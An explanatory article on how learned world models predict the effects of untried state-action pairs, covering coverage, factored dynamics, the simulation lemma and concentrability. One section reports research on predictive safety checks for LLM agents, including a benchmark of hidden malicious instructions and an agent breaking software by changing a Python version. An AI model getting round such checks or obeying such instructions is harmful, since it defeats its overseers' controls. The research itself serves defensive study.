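# Predicting the effects of untried state-action pairs: how learned world models generalise

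## States, actions and the size of the full table

A world model is a learned approximation of an environment that predicts what will happen next, given a situation and an action. Researchers in robotics, game playing and industrial control train such models so that an agent can compare the likely results of its actions before taking any of them. The training data come from actions already taken, which are usually a small part of what the agent could do. Much of a world model's value therefore lies in its predictions for combinations of situation and action that nobody has tried. Whether those predictions can be trusted depends on how well the model generalises.

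The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from experience which actions to choose. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. An *action* is one of the things the agent can do in it, and a *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The *transition function* gives, for every state $s$ and action $a$, the probability of each possible next state $s'$:

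$$P(s' \mid s, a)$$

In a deterministic environment one next state has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual framework, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a numerical reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. Predicting effects doesn't require the reward, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) leave it out in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as any approximation $\hat P$ of the transition function whose error stays within a stated bound, $|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)| \le \epsilon$.

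The Markov assumption requires the state to include all past information that helps predict the result of an action. Suppose a plant has a corroding valve that no gauge measures. The same action can then have different results even when the gauge readings are identical, so the readings alone are not a state. A common remedy is to treat the recent history of readings as the state, which makes the set of states much larger.

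### Counting the pairs

A chemical plant might have 12 gauges, each showing one of 10 readings, and a control panel with 20 settings. A state is a list of 12 readings, one from each gauge. Any combination of readings is possible, so there are $10^{12}$ (a trillion) states.

A *state-action pair* is one state together with one action the agent could take in it. The set of all such pairs is the Cartesian product of the states and the actions, written $S \times A$. It matches every state with every action, as matching thirteen ranks with four suits gives 52 playing cards. The size of this *full product* is the number of states times the number of actions. For the plant, that is $10^{12} \times 20 = 2 \times 10^{13}$ pairs.

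At one trial a second, trying each pair once takes about 630,000 years. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that an operator can put the plant into any state on demand, that no trial wrecks the equipment, and that one trial per pair is enough. If the plant's response is partly random, one trial gives only one sample from the distribution of possible next states. A hundred trials per pair, enough to estimate a probability to within five or ten percentage points, would take 63 million years. Storing the results would also be impractical. The full table needs a row for each pair and a column for each possible next state, which makes $2 \times 10^{25}$ entries. At four bytes an entry, it would fill 80 trillion one-terabyte drives.

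Faster trials and bigger drives do not help much, because adding a thirteenth gauge multiplies the number of state-action pairs by ten and the number of table entries by a hundred.

Many of these pairs will never come up, because the gauge readings are physically linked. A vessel at high pressure, for example, may never show a low temperature. The reachable set is probably far smaller than the full product, but nobody has a list of it. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for world models, notes that the true reachable set is often unknown, which is one reason it is hard to tell whether a dataset covers enough.

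Continuous states and actions cannot all be listed, even in principle. There is always another temperature between any two, and even an infinite list would leave some out. Rounding values into bins makes the table finite, but readings in the same bin share an entry even if something important happens between them, and finer bins make the table much larger again. For example, the dataset that Hansen and Wang (2026) built for *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* holds recordings from 210 simulated control tasks whose actions consist of up to 16 continuous numbers. Dividing each of the 16 into ten bins gives $10^{16}$ actions. The observations are colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, and at 256 levels per colour channel, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Nearly all of those images are noise that no camera will ever record, but a full table would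 still need entries for them.

### A function in place of the table

A learned world model replaces the table with a function $\hat P_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$, where $\theta$ is a list of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training starts from recorded transitions, each a triple $(s_i, a_i, s'_i)$ of state, action and next state. A common procedure adjusts $\theta$ until the function gives high probability to the next states that in fact followed:

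$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; -\sum_i \log \hat P_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

Other procedures minimise the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded next state.

A trial with the panel at setting 4 fills in part of one row of the table and leaves the others blank. The function uses the same parameters for every pair, so training on a transition recorded at one pair also changes its predictions for others. It returns a prediction for any of the $2 \times 10^{13}$ pairs, even if nothing in the training data is relevant to that pair. An engineer can see which rows of a table are empty, but the function's output doesn't show which predictions lack supporting data unless someone adds a way to indicate it.

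People also use the term "world model" more broadly than this. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition and notes that the term is also applied to video generators that take no action as input. It proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast future states from actions, from generators of realistic footage. A generator without an action input can continue a scene plausibly, but it cannot predict the effect of a given state-action pair. Models that do take actions differ in what they predict. Another survey, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), lists images, learned internal states, structured physical states and abstract symbolic states.

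The most visible world models generate video frames. One is Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. One network compresses each frame into a compact code. A second uses the past codes and the mouse and keyboard actions to generate the code of the next frame, which a decoder turns back into a picture. The model has 2 billion parameters, about a ten-quadrillionth of the number of entries in the plant's table, and learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play in the video game Minecraft. A human player then attempted 16 tasks inside the generated game, such as building a wall, and completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, which went to a small group of testers in October 2026, also generates its scenes frame by frame while a user steers, according to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils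 Genie 4* (2026). Anyone can judge such predictions by eye. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) lists slow generation and inconsistent physics as drawbacks.

Other models predict in a learned representation instead of predicting images. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, called features, and a predictor maps the features and an action to the next features. DINO-WM uses a fixed encoder from an existing image model, while LeWorldModel trains its encoder and predictor together. The predictor does not have to model details that are irrelevant to the task, such as the texture of a wall, but it also cannot use any information the encoder discards. Each model's error has its own scale, which makes the models harder to compare. Nam and colleagues, who tested both of these models alongside video generators, advise caution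 in comparing their prediction errors.

A model can also be a set of rules or code. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents OneLife, a system whose model is a collection of small programs, or laws, each with a precondition and an effect on a small part of the state. A fitting step then weights the laws by how well they predict the recorded transitions. For the plant, one law might be that if the relief valve is open and the pressure gauge shows more than 6, pressure falls by one or two steps. An engineer can read and correct such a law. The law also leaves out most of the gauges, which makes sense only if the plant has *factored dynamics*, meaning that each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current state and action. OneLife learned from a single episode of a survival game, without rewards or instructions, and modelled 16 of 23 test scenarios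 better than an earlier code-based system. However, it needed a version of the game that exposes its whole state as structured text, which a camera does not provide. *PROWBench* (2026) describes hybrids in which code tracks the state and a generative model draws it.

### Seen pairs, recombinations and new values

A smaller version of the plant has one gauge with three temperature readings and one control with three cooling settings. The operators cool hard when the vessel is hot and hardly at all when it is cold. This way of choosing actions, which produced the data, is called the *behaviour policy*. In this example, 2,000 recorded transitions are distributed as follows:

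| Temperature | Cooling off | Cooling half | Cooling full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 480 | 20 | 0 |
| Normal | 60 | 900 | 40 |
| Hot | 0 | 3 | 497 |

The *support* of the data is the set of values, or combinations of values, that occur in them. All three temperatures and all three settings are in the support, but only seven of the nine combinations of temperature and setting are.

*Coverage* is how well the data represent the pairs that users will query, so it depends on the queries as well as the data. An engineer who queries each pair in proportion to how often the operators used it will almost always land in a well-filled cell. A planning program that compares every setting at every temperature will land in an empty cell two times in nine, and in a cell with three records one time in nine. The cell with three records is in the support but has poor coverage.

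Queries to this model come in three kinds. The first is a pair seen in training, such as hot with full cooling. The second is a *recombination* of values that each appear often in the data but never together, such as hot with cooling off. A safety engineer would most want to know about this pair, but the operators had good reason to avoid it. The third involves a value outside the support, such as a fourth temperature band that the vessel never entered during recording.

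Nam and colleagues write this down for a state with $K$ parts. Let $\mathcal{Z}_k$ be the set of values that part $k$ takes somewhere in the training data, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions that occur there. All the combinations one could build from familiar values form the set

$$\mathcal{C}^{\times} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{Z}_k\right) \times \mathcal{A}$$

The combinations that occur in training, $\mathcal{C}^{\text{tr}}$, are a subset of $\mathcal{C}^{\times}$, and the recombinations are the rest, $\mathcal{C}^{\times} \setminus \mathcal{C}^{\text{tr}}$. If some values never occur in training, $\mathcal{C}^{\times}$ is smaller than the full product.

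Because a state has parts, a recombination can also be a new mixture of gauge readings, which makes the category enormous. The plant with 12 gauges, for example, might have just 20 records, one for each control setting. In each record all 12 gauges show the same reading, and the records run through the ten readings twice. Every reading of every gauge then occurs in the data, and so does every setting, so the other 19,999,999,999,980 pairs all count as recombinations. We therefore learn very little about how hard a query is from knowing that each of its values appears in the data.

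The boundary between seen and unseen pairs is less clear in continuous data, because no pair recurs exactly and "seen" has to mean close to something in the data. Nam and colleagues check separately whether the values in each part of their test data fall within the training range, lie near the training average relative to the usual spread, and avoid regions with very little training data. They also count how many test combinations of state and action fall where training combinations are reasonably dense. If the test data pass the separate checks but this count is low, the test consists largely of combinations of ordinary values that are rare or missing in the training data.

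One of their examples comes from Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block into a target position. In expert recordings, an agent far from the block moves towards it. It hardly ever moves further away, although the position and the direction of travel are each ordinary on their own. Gaps like this are common because most recordings come from someone pursuing a goal. Mixing recordings from several policies narrows the gaps, but it is hard to say by how much without knowing the reachable set. If the archive is fixed, recording the missing pairs may be impossible. Nam and colleagues think it is fair to expect a model that has learned the dynamics to handle recombinations, but that values outside the support may be too much to expect. Even for recombinations, the training data do not determine the prediction. Two models can make the same predictions for all 2,000 of the operators'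 records and different ones for a hot vessel with the cooling off.

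## Why a learned model is expected to cover pairs nobody has tried

A prediction for a hot vessel with the cooling off has to rest on something besides the operators' records. The case for trusting such predictions has four premises:

1. The world has regularities that link state-action pairs to one another.
2. A learner can find those regularities from a small share of the pairs.
3. The effect of a single step is easier to generalise than the long-run value of an action.
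4. An agent queries the model only for pairs that bear on a decision, so nobody has to list the full product.

### A world without regularities

Suppose someone had filled in the plant's table by lottery, drawing the next state for each pair at random from the trillion possible states. Trying one pair then reveals nothing about any other. If a learner has tried $m$ of $N$ pairs and there are $S$ states, the expected number of pairs it can predict correctly is at most

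$$m + \frac{N-m}{S}$$

Every learning method has a one-in-a-trillion chance of correctly predicting the effect of an untried pair. Getting the whole table right requires trying all $2 \times 10^{13}$ pairs.

Untried pairs can be just as unpredictable when the results are partly random. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) uses an artificial environment in which each pair leads to a good state with its own probability and otherwise to a bad one. Samples from one pair carry no information about the probability at another. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved a lower bound that holds for every algorithm, even one that can request a sample of any pair at will. In the hardest environments, estimating the long-run value of all $N$ pairs to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of failure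 of at most $\delta$, takes at least

$$T = \frac{N}{c_1 (1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2} \log \frac{N}{c_2 \delta}$$

samples. Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Doubling the number of pairs slightly more than doubles the samples. Later work has not removed this dependence: *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds that still grow with states times actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes how results for structured problems replace that product with smaller quantities.

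In the small plant, a regularity can determine the results of untried pairs. If the plant's response is deterministic, there are $3^9 = 19{,}683$ ways to fill in the nine cells. Seven cells have records, which leaves nine possible tables. The regularity is that more cooling never leaves the vessel hotter, and a hotter start never leaves it colder. If the records show that a normal vessel turns hot with the cooling off, a hot vessel with the cooling off must stay hot. If they show that a cold vessel stays cold at half cooling, it must also stay cold at full cooling. These two results fill the missing cells, so only one table is possible.

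The records don't prove that the rule holds for untried pairs. No-free-lunch theorems show that no single algorithm can do well on all problems without strong assumptions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are biased towards that kind of structure. This is a good reason to trust the rule for ordinary pairs, but a weaker one for pairs that people had reason to avoid. For example, leaving a hot vessel uncooled might start a reaction that never occurs at lower temperatures and burst the vessel, an outcome that a rule about three temperature bands doesn't cover.

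### Finding the regularities from few pairs

Unlike a store of recorded transitions, a learned model can make predictions for states that were never recorded. Many reinforcement learning systems keep such a store and train on it repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) points out that the store already matches a perfect model at the states it contains, so an imperfect learned model that starts from those same states should do no better. On Atari video games, an agent using replay outscored a published model-based agent while using less experience and less computation. However, the paper lists planning from a state never seen before among the uses of a model.

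*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between replay and a learned model with an example. An agent once crossed a stream on a fallen tree and found food on the other side. Elsewhere it pushed over a decaying tree and gained nothing. Now it comes to a decaying tree beside a stream, with food on the far bank. The state has two binary factors, (tree fallen, food across stream). The agent has learned that (1,1) leads to food and that pushing the tree in (0,0) leads to (1,0). It is now in (0,1), where it has never pushed a tree, so replay gives it no reason to rate pushing highly. A model with the rule that pushing fells the tree, whether or not there is food nearby, predicts that pushing leads to (1,1), which the agent has learned leads to food.

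The agent's experience is consistent with a world where trees near food stand firm, so only experiments can show whether a network will learn the useful rule. Young and colleagues tested this in three-by-three grid mazes with the goal in one corner. Eight cells can hold a wall, which gives 256 possible layouts. The training data contained every transition from the eight layouts with a single wall, plus varying amounts of data from a few layouts with two walls. The model was an ordinary small neural network with no built-in assumption of factored dynamics. It predicted the agent's position almost perfectly throughout the two-wall layouts, including for pairs missing from the data. It had apparently learned that a move depends only on where the agent is and whether the next cell has a wall.

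The same network did badly in a control experiment on a grid without walls, where the input had a separate on-off number for each cell the agent could occupy. The model fell further behind replay as the grid grew. Such a grid is very regular, since moving right adds one to the column number almost everywhere. But the encoding hid this regularity because the inputs for neighbouring cells had nothing in common, so the network had to memorise every move. Regularities in an environment therefore help a learner little if its inputs don't expose them. Theorems about factored dynamics, covered later, show how few samples can be enough when the learner has access to the structure.

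### One step compared with the long run

An agent could also skip predicting next states and learn directly how good each action is. The *action value* $q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Networks that estimate action values also generalise, so it isn't obvious why a model of next states should generalise better.

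Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, use the example of pool balls. When the balls are far apart, the motion of each one over the next instant doesn't depend on the others, so a rule learned for one ball also works in arrangements nobody has seen. The long-run value of a shot, however, depends on later collisions, and therefore on the positions of all the balls together. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that some systems have parts that never interact, and that value estimates sometimes generalise well for other reasons. They hypothesise, but do not prove, that effects become entangled very quickly in complex natural systems.

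Young and colleagues proved a related theorem for deterministic environments with a known reward function $r$. Correct action values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the next state:

$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \max_{a'} q(s',a')$$

A learner without a model can test candidate value functions against this equation at each recorded transition and discard those that fail. A learner with a model instead discards the transition functions that contradict the data, and keeps only value functions that are correct under one of those that remain. The theorem shows that using a model never leaves more candidates and sometimes leaves fewer. The advantage disappears if the true transition function could be any table.

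In their example, the state consists of two bits and a countdown that starts at 2. The agent earns a reward of 1 if both bits are on when the countdown reaches 0. The learner knows that the next value of each bit depends only on that bit and the action. Six recorded transitions, out of 36 possible state-action pairs, are then enough to work out that one action flips the left bit, another flips the right bit and the third changes neither. With both bits off and two steps left, the agent can flip one bit and then the other, so the correct value is 1. But a value function that is 0 everywhere except in the rewarded state satisfies the Bellman equation at all six transitions, because none of them reaches the reward. Without a model, the learner cannot rule out this value function.

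The maze experiment shows the same effect with neural networks. One agent learned action values from replay alone. Two others learned them from *rollouts*, which are sequences of states the model predicts by taking its own predictions as input. One of these two used single-step rollouts and the other used ten-step rollouts. Each agent had 30 training runs, and every update used the same number of real or imagined transitions. An agent failed if most of its runs chose a wrong action in any cell of a two-wall maze.

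| Training data from the two-wall mazes | Replay | One-step rollouts | Ten-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every transition | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only the cell furthest from the goal | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

One two-wall maze shows why the replay agent struggled with path-only data. The agent must move right from the bottom middle cell, which is a bad move in every single-wall maze, and it had no records of the alternatives in the new maze. The failures in the bottom row have a different cause. All rollouts started from recorded states, so without data from the two-wall mazes the agents never used the model there. Young and colleagues note that planning from the agent's current position would help.

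They also tested larger tasks, again with 30 runs per agent. The simple model beat replay on the harder versions of random mazes and of a grid of buttons that the agent had to switch on. Its lead was greater with 100,000 steps of experience than with a million. These environments were chosen for their factored structure, which favours the model. The agents were also occasionally moved to rewarding states, and removing this help generally hurt the model-based agent.

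In another task, the agent had to take up to nine actions in exactly the right order. Random play gets all nine right about once in 387 million attempts. Surprisingly, learned models led to better scores than a perfect model on some of the harder versions, because their errors smoothed out the reward and gave the agent partial credit for nearly succeeding. So a good score with a learned model is weak evidence that its predictions are accurate.

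A drawback of generalising one step at a time is that the agent has to chain predictions to work out what happens in the long run, and any of them can be wrong. If each step of a rollout has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, only about 37% of 100-step rollouts will be free of errors.

### Querying only what a decision needs

To choose among the plant's 20 control settings, a planner needs 20 predictions from the current state, one for each setting. If the predictions are deterministic, comparing every sequence of five settings takes about 3.4 million predictions. That is fewer than one for every five million possible state-action pairs.

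*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan et al., 2026) applies this idea to language models that work in office software and customer-service systems. The state of such a system can include millions of files, so the simulator, also a language model, looks up only what it needs to predict the result of one proposed action. It can read the real system but not change it. A customer's record might identify an account, which identifies a policy, which refers to an exception. If there are $D$ such links with $K$ possibilities at each, following the chain takes at most $D+1$ lookups, while a method that has to choose all its lookups in advance needs on the order of $K^D$. With four links and ten possibilities each, that is 5 lookups compared with nearly 10,000.

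In one test, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulated 16 attempts at each retail customer-service task and picked one to carry out. The chosen attempt succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 19% when the simulator instead worked from a fixed description of the system.

Even if a planner queries few pairs, the model has to be reliable on a much larger set, because nobody knows in advance which pairs the planner will query. A planner looks for actions with good predicted results, and an untried action may look good only because the model is wrong about it. Van Hasselt and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist. An agent that tries the shortcut will at least collect the data needed to correct the error. This is fine in a maze, but in a chemical plant the attempt could cause an accident.

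### Checking an action before taking it

These predictions can be used for planning or for training a policy on imagined transitions, as in the maze experiments. Robotics researchers also test finished policies inside a model. A model can also be used to check a proposed action and block it if the predicted result is bad. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would go further and require a proof about the result. Checking is the most demanding of these uses in one respect, because a model that is right about nearly all actions is still no good for it if it misses the few harmful ones.

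Researchers are actively studying such checks for language models that operate computers, where testing an action by taking it is risky because a single wrong click can destroy a document. *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict the next screen in Word, Excel and PowerPoint for each action an agent is considering. Seeing the predicted screens raised GPT-4o's task score from 0.456 to 0.472, but adding a text description of the predicted change usually lowered scores. Training can also improve a language model's own predictions, as in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), where it raised accuracy from 69.9% to 78.3% on recorded command-line tasks.

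Safety results can look much stronger. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict the short-term and long-term results of each action and check them against a set of safety policies. One danger they considered is that an agent changes a computer's Python version to get a project running and breaks other software that depends on the old version. On a benchmark of hidden malicious instructions, the check raised the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies from 54.8% to 97.6%. The gain was smaller for delayed harms, where compliance rose from 93.2% to 100%.

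In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether gains like these come from the predictions. Four language models carried out digital workflows and simulated household tasks under three conditions: without predictions, with a world model they could consult but were free to ignore, and with a gate that blocked actions based on the predictions and made the agent propose alternatives.

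On the digital workflows, the gate raised all four safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. It lowered one model's task completion by 8.4 points and used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as working without predictions. Optional advice raised two safety scores and lowered the other two.

The household results were less consistent. With the gate, the share of tasks confirmed as successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash and fell from 28% to 21% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Some of this may be noise, since GPT-5.6-Terra's share fell from 27.5% to 22% when the optional world model was available, even though the agent never consulted it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) likewise finds that many agents seldom use a world model offered as a tool, and that more capable agents use it even less.

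Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions that the gate gave to Qwen3.5-27B on the digital workflows. Replacing them with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5. Some of the gate's benefit therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent, regardless of what the prediction contains. In another variant, the researchers ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and reported the actual result. The safety score was 84.7, compared with 85.1 for the learned predictions. Even the true result of the next action did not prevent violations later in the task. Those later violations are harder to predict. On recorded runs, several models detected a much smaller share of the risky steps when asked about actions beyond the next one.

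## What an accuracy claim about every pair has to mean

Suppose a network trained on the small plant's 2,000 records learns the shortcut that a hot vessel always returns to normal one step later. This fits 497 of the 500 hot records, because the operators used full cooling in those. In the other three they used half cooling and the vessel stayed hot, as it also would with the cooling off. The network predicts the next state of cold and normal vessels correctly at every cooling setting.

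The model's developers could truthfully report an accuracy of 99.85%. Whether the model is accurate in any other sense depends on which pairs they check and how far ahead they predict. For example, if a coolant-saving policy always uses half cooling and starts with a hot vessel, the vessel in reality never cools down.

| Accuracy claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low average error on the training distribution | Predict the next state for all 2,000 records | 3 wrong (0.15%) |
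| Low average error on the pairs a given policy visits | Predict each next state while the coolant-saving policy runs | All wrong |
| Low worst-case error over all pairs | Predict the next state for all nine pairs | 2 wrong, both with full confidence |
| Low error over long rollouts | Predict 100 steps of the coolant-saving policy in advance | Predicted normal throughout, actually hot throughout |

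A low worst-case error implies a low average error on any distribution of pairs, since an average can't exceed the maximum. But the average error on a particular distribution can be low even when the error on some pairs is large. Even a low worst-case error doesn't guarantee accurate long rollouts, because small errors can add up.

When results are partly random, "wrong" needs a numerical measure. The usual one is the L1 error, which adds up the differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every next state:

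$$\|P(\cdot \mid s,a) - \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)\|_1 = \sum_{s'} |P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)|$$

The L1 error runs from 0 to 2, and half of it is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. An L1 error of 0.01 therefore means that half a percent of the probability is misplaced. Limiting the L1 error is stricter than limiting the error in each probability separately, as Richens and colleagues' definition does. With a trillion possible next states, a model can have every probability correct to within one in a million and still get the whole distribution wrong.

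### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds how much small one-step errors can distort a long-run prediction. Kearns and Singh introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) to work out how often an agent must try each action before it can rely on its estimates. Their version limits the error of each transition probability separately, and the permitted error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of states. Later authors restated the lemma in terms of the L1 error, which removed the number of states from the formula. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a short proof of this form.

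The proof fixes a policy and compares its true value $V(s)$ with the value $\hat V(s)$ that the model predicts. A value is the total expected reward from state $s$ onwards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Assume that the model has the correct rewards $R(s)$ and that its L1 error is at most $\varepsilon$ at every pair. Write $P(s' \mid s)$ for the probability of the next state when the policy chooses the action. Each value is then the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

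$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V(s') \qquad \hat V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\, \hat V(s')$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the rewards. Adding and subtracting $\gamma \sum \hat P V$ then separates the error made at this step from the errors made later:

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)\big) V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s) \big(V(s') - \hat V(s')\big)$$

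In the first term, both distributions add up to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every $V(s')$ changes nothing. Subtracting the midpoint of the scale, $1/(2(1-\gamma))$, leaves numbers no larger than $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ in size. The first term is therefore at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$. The second is $\gamma$ times an average of value errors, so it is at most $\gamma\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest value error in any state. Together these give

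$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma\Delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, values run from 0 to 100. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the model misplaces at most half a percent of the probability for any state-action pair, but the bound on the error in value is 49.5, about half the range. Above an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.02, the bound exceeds 100 and so excludes no possible error. Guaranteeing a value to within one point requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0002, which allows one part in 10,000 of the probability to be misplaced.

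The factor $1-\gamma$ appears squared because the model can be wrong at every step, and each error can affect all the rewards that follow. Reward errors have a smaller effect, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. A reward error of up to $\varepsilon_R$ per step adds only $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ to the bound.

The standard proof is too pessimistic in one respect. It lets the model misplace another $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability at every step, even when the total comes to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted distributions overlap. After $t$ steps, the overlap is at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$. For a model with correct rewards, this leads to the bound

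$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

which is 33.1 for the same numbers. No smaller bound is possible, because an example reaches it. Imagine a plant that runs perfectly for ever and earns a reward of 1 at each step, so its true value is 100. A model that wrongly gives it a 0.5% chance of permanent shutdown at each step has an L1 error of 0.01 and predicts a value of 66.9.

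Both bounds apply to a policy chosen in advance. If the agent instead picks whichever policy looks best in the model, the loss can be twice the bound, because the model may undervalue the policy that is really best and overvalue the one the agent picks.

### Rounding away the errors of a rollout

The overlap formula also applies to rollouts. With an L1 error of 0.01 at every step, the true and predicted distributions still overlap by at least 60% after 100 steps, but may overlap by less than 1% after 1,000. These are worst cases. Errors can also cancel out or fade, for example when a thermostat brings a vessel back to the same temperature from any starting point.

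*Learning Discrete World Models for Heuristic Search* (Agostinelli and Soltani, 2024) describes DeepCubeAI, a system that learns to solve puzzles from images and prevents small prediction errors from adding up. An encoder turns each image into a list of zeros and ones, 400 of them for the Rubik's cube, and the model predicts the next list from the current list and an action. The model's outputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the system rounds each one before using it as input for the next step. Rounding removes any error below 0.5. For example, an output of 0.93 that should have been 1 becomes 1.

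The training data for the cube were 300,000 transitions from random moves, a tiny sample for a puzzle with about 43 quintillion positions. Agostinelli and Soltani ran the model through ten sequences of 10,000 random moves and compared its reconstructed images with the real ones. The error did not grow, but a version without rounding drifted badly on the cube. On three other puzzles, even that version accumulated no error, possibly because very little changes from one step to the next. In Sokoban, for example, where an agent pushes boxes around a grid, random play soon leaves the boxes stuck against walls.

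With a search procedure added, the system solved all 1,000 test cubes, and 999 of 1,000 when the start and goal positions were swapped. The one failure may have come from an error above 0.5, which rounding turns into a wrong state. The solutions averaged about 23 moves, so they are good evidence that the model is accurate for moves chosen by a search, but not that it stays accurate over thousands of them.

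The method assumes a deterministic environment in which each image shows the full state. If a vessel has an even chance of warming or cooling, no single list of bits is the correct prediction. Rounding can also erase small changes. If a vessel warms by a fifth of a gauge reading per step, its new state would round back to the old reading every time, and the model would predict that it never warms. A cube doesn't have this problem because its states are discrete. The encoder must also be suited to prediction. When Agostinelli and Soltani trained the encoder before the model, the predictions were no longer perfect.

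### From the training data to another policy

The worst-case version of the simulation lemma requires accuracy at every pair, including pairs that no sensible policy would visit. To evaluate a single policy $\pi$, the average error over the pairs it visits is enough. The proof is nearly the same. If the first term uses $\hat V$ in place of $V$, the second term becomes an average over the true next states, and the same step can be repeated along the path that the policy really takes. The result is

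$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^\pi} \|P(\cdot \mid s,a) - \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)\|_1$$

where $J(\pi)$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ are the true and predicted values averaged over the starting states, and $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its time that the policy spends at each pair, with later steps counting for less. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a bound of this kind.

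Developers can't measure that average before running the policy. What they can estimate is the average error on the training distribution $\rho$. The *concentrability coefficient* converts one into the other. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a pair and how often the pair occurs in the data:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)}$$

The average error under the policy is at most $C_\pi$ times the average error in training. When started hot, the coolant-saving policy spends all its time at one pair, which makes up 3 of the 2,000 records, so $C_\pi$ is $1/0.0015$, or about 667. The shortcut model has an average L1 error of 0.003 on the training data, and 667 times that is 2, the largest L1 error possible. The bound is exact in this case because the model is wrong at every step.

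For a policy that leaves a hot vessel uncooled, the coefficient is infinite, because the data contain no such pair. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, when the coefficient for the best policy is infinite, the data alone cannot support consistent improvement. That coefficient can't be computed exactly from the data, because nobody knows the best policy. A claim of accuracy under every policy must use the maximum coefficient over all policies, which *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) distinguishes from the coefficient for a single policy. The maximum is often much larger.

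Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound that shows how these ratios affect an agent that learns a model from a fixed dataset and then optimises a policy in it. The bound multiplies the model's training error by the average of two coefficients. The first is for whichever good policy the agent is compared with, and it is unavoidable because an agent can't be expected to match a policy that spends its time where the data are sparse. The second is for the policy the agent eventually learns, which nobody knows when collecting the data.

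The safest dataset is then often one spread evenly over all pairs, but even this may not help much. In the plant with 12 gauges, each pair would make up one part in $2 \times 10^{13}$ of the data, so a policy that stays at one pair would have a coefficient of $2 \times 10^{13}$, and the guarantee would again depend on the size of the full table.

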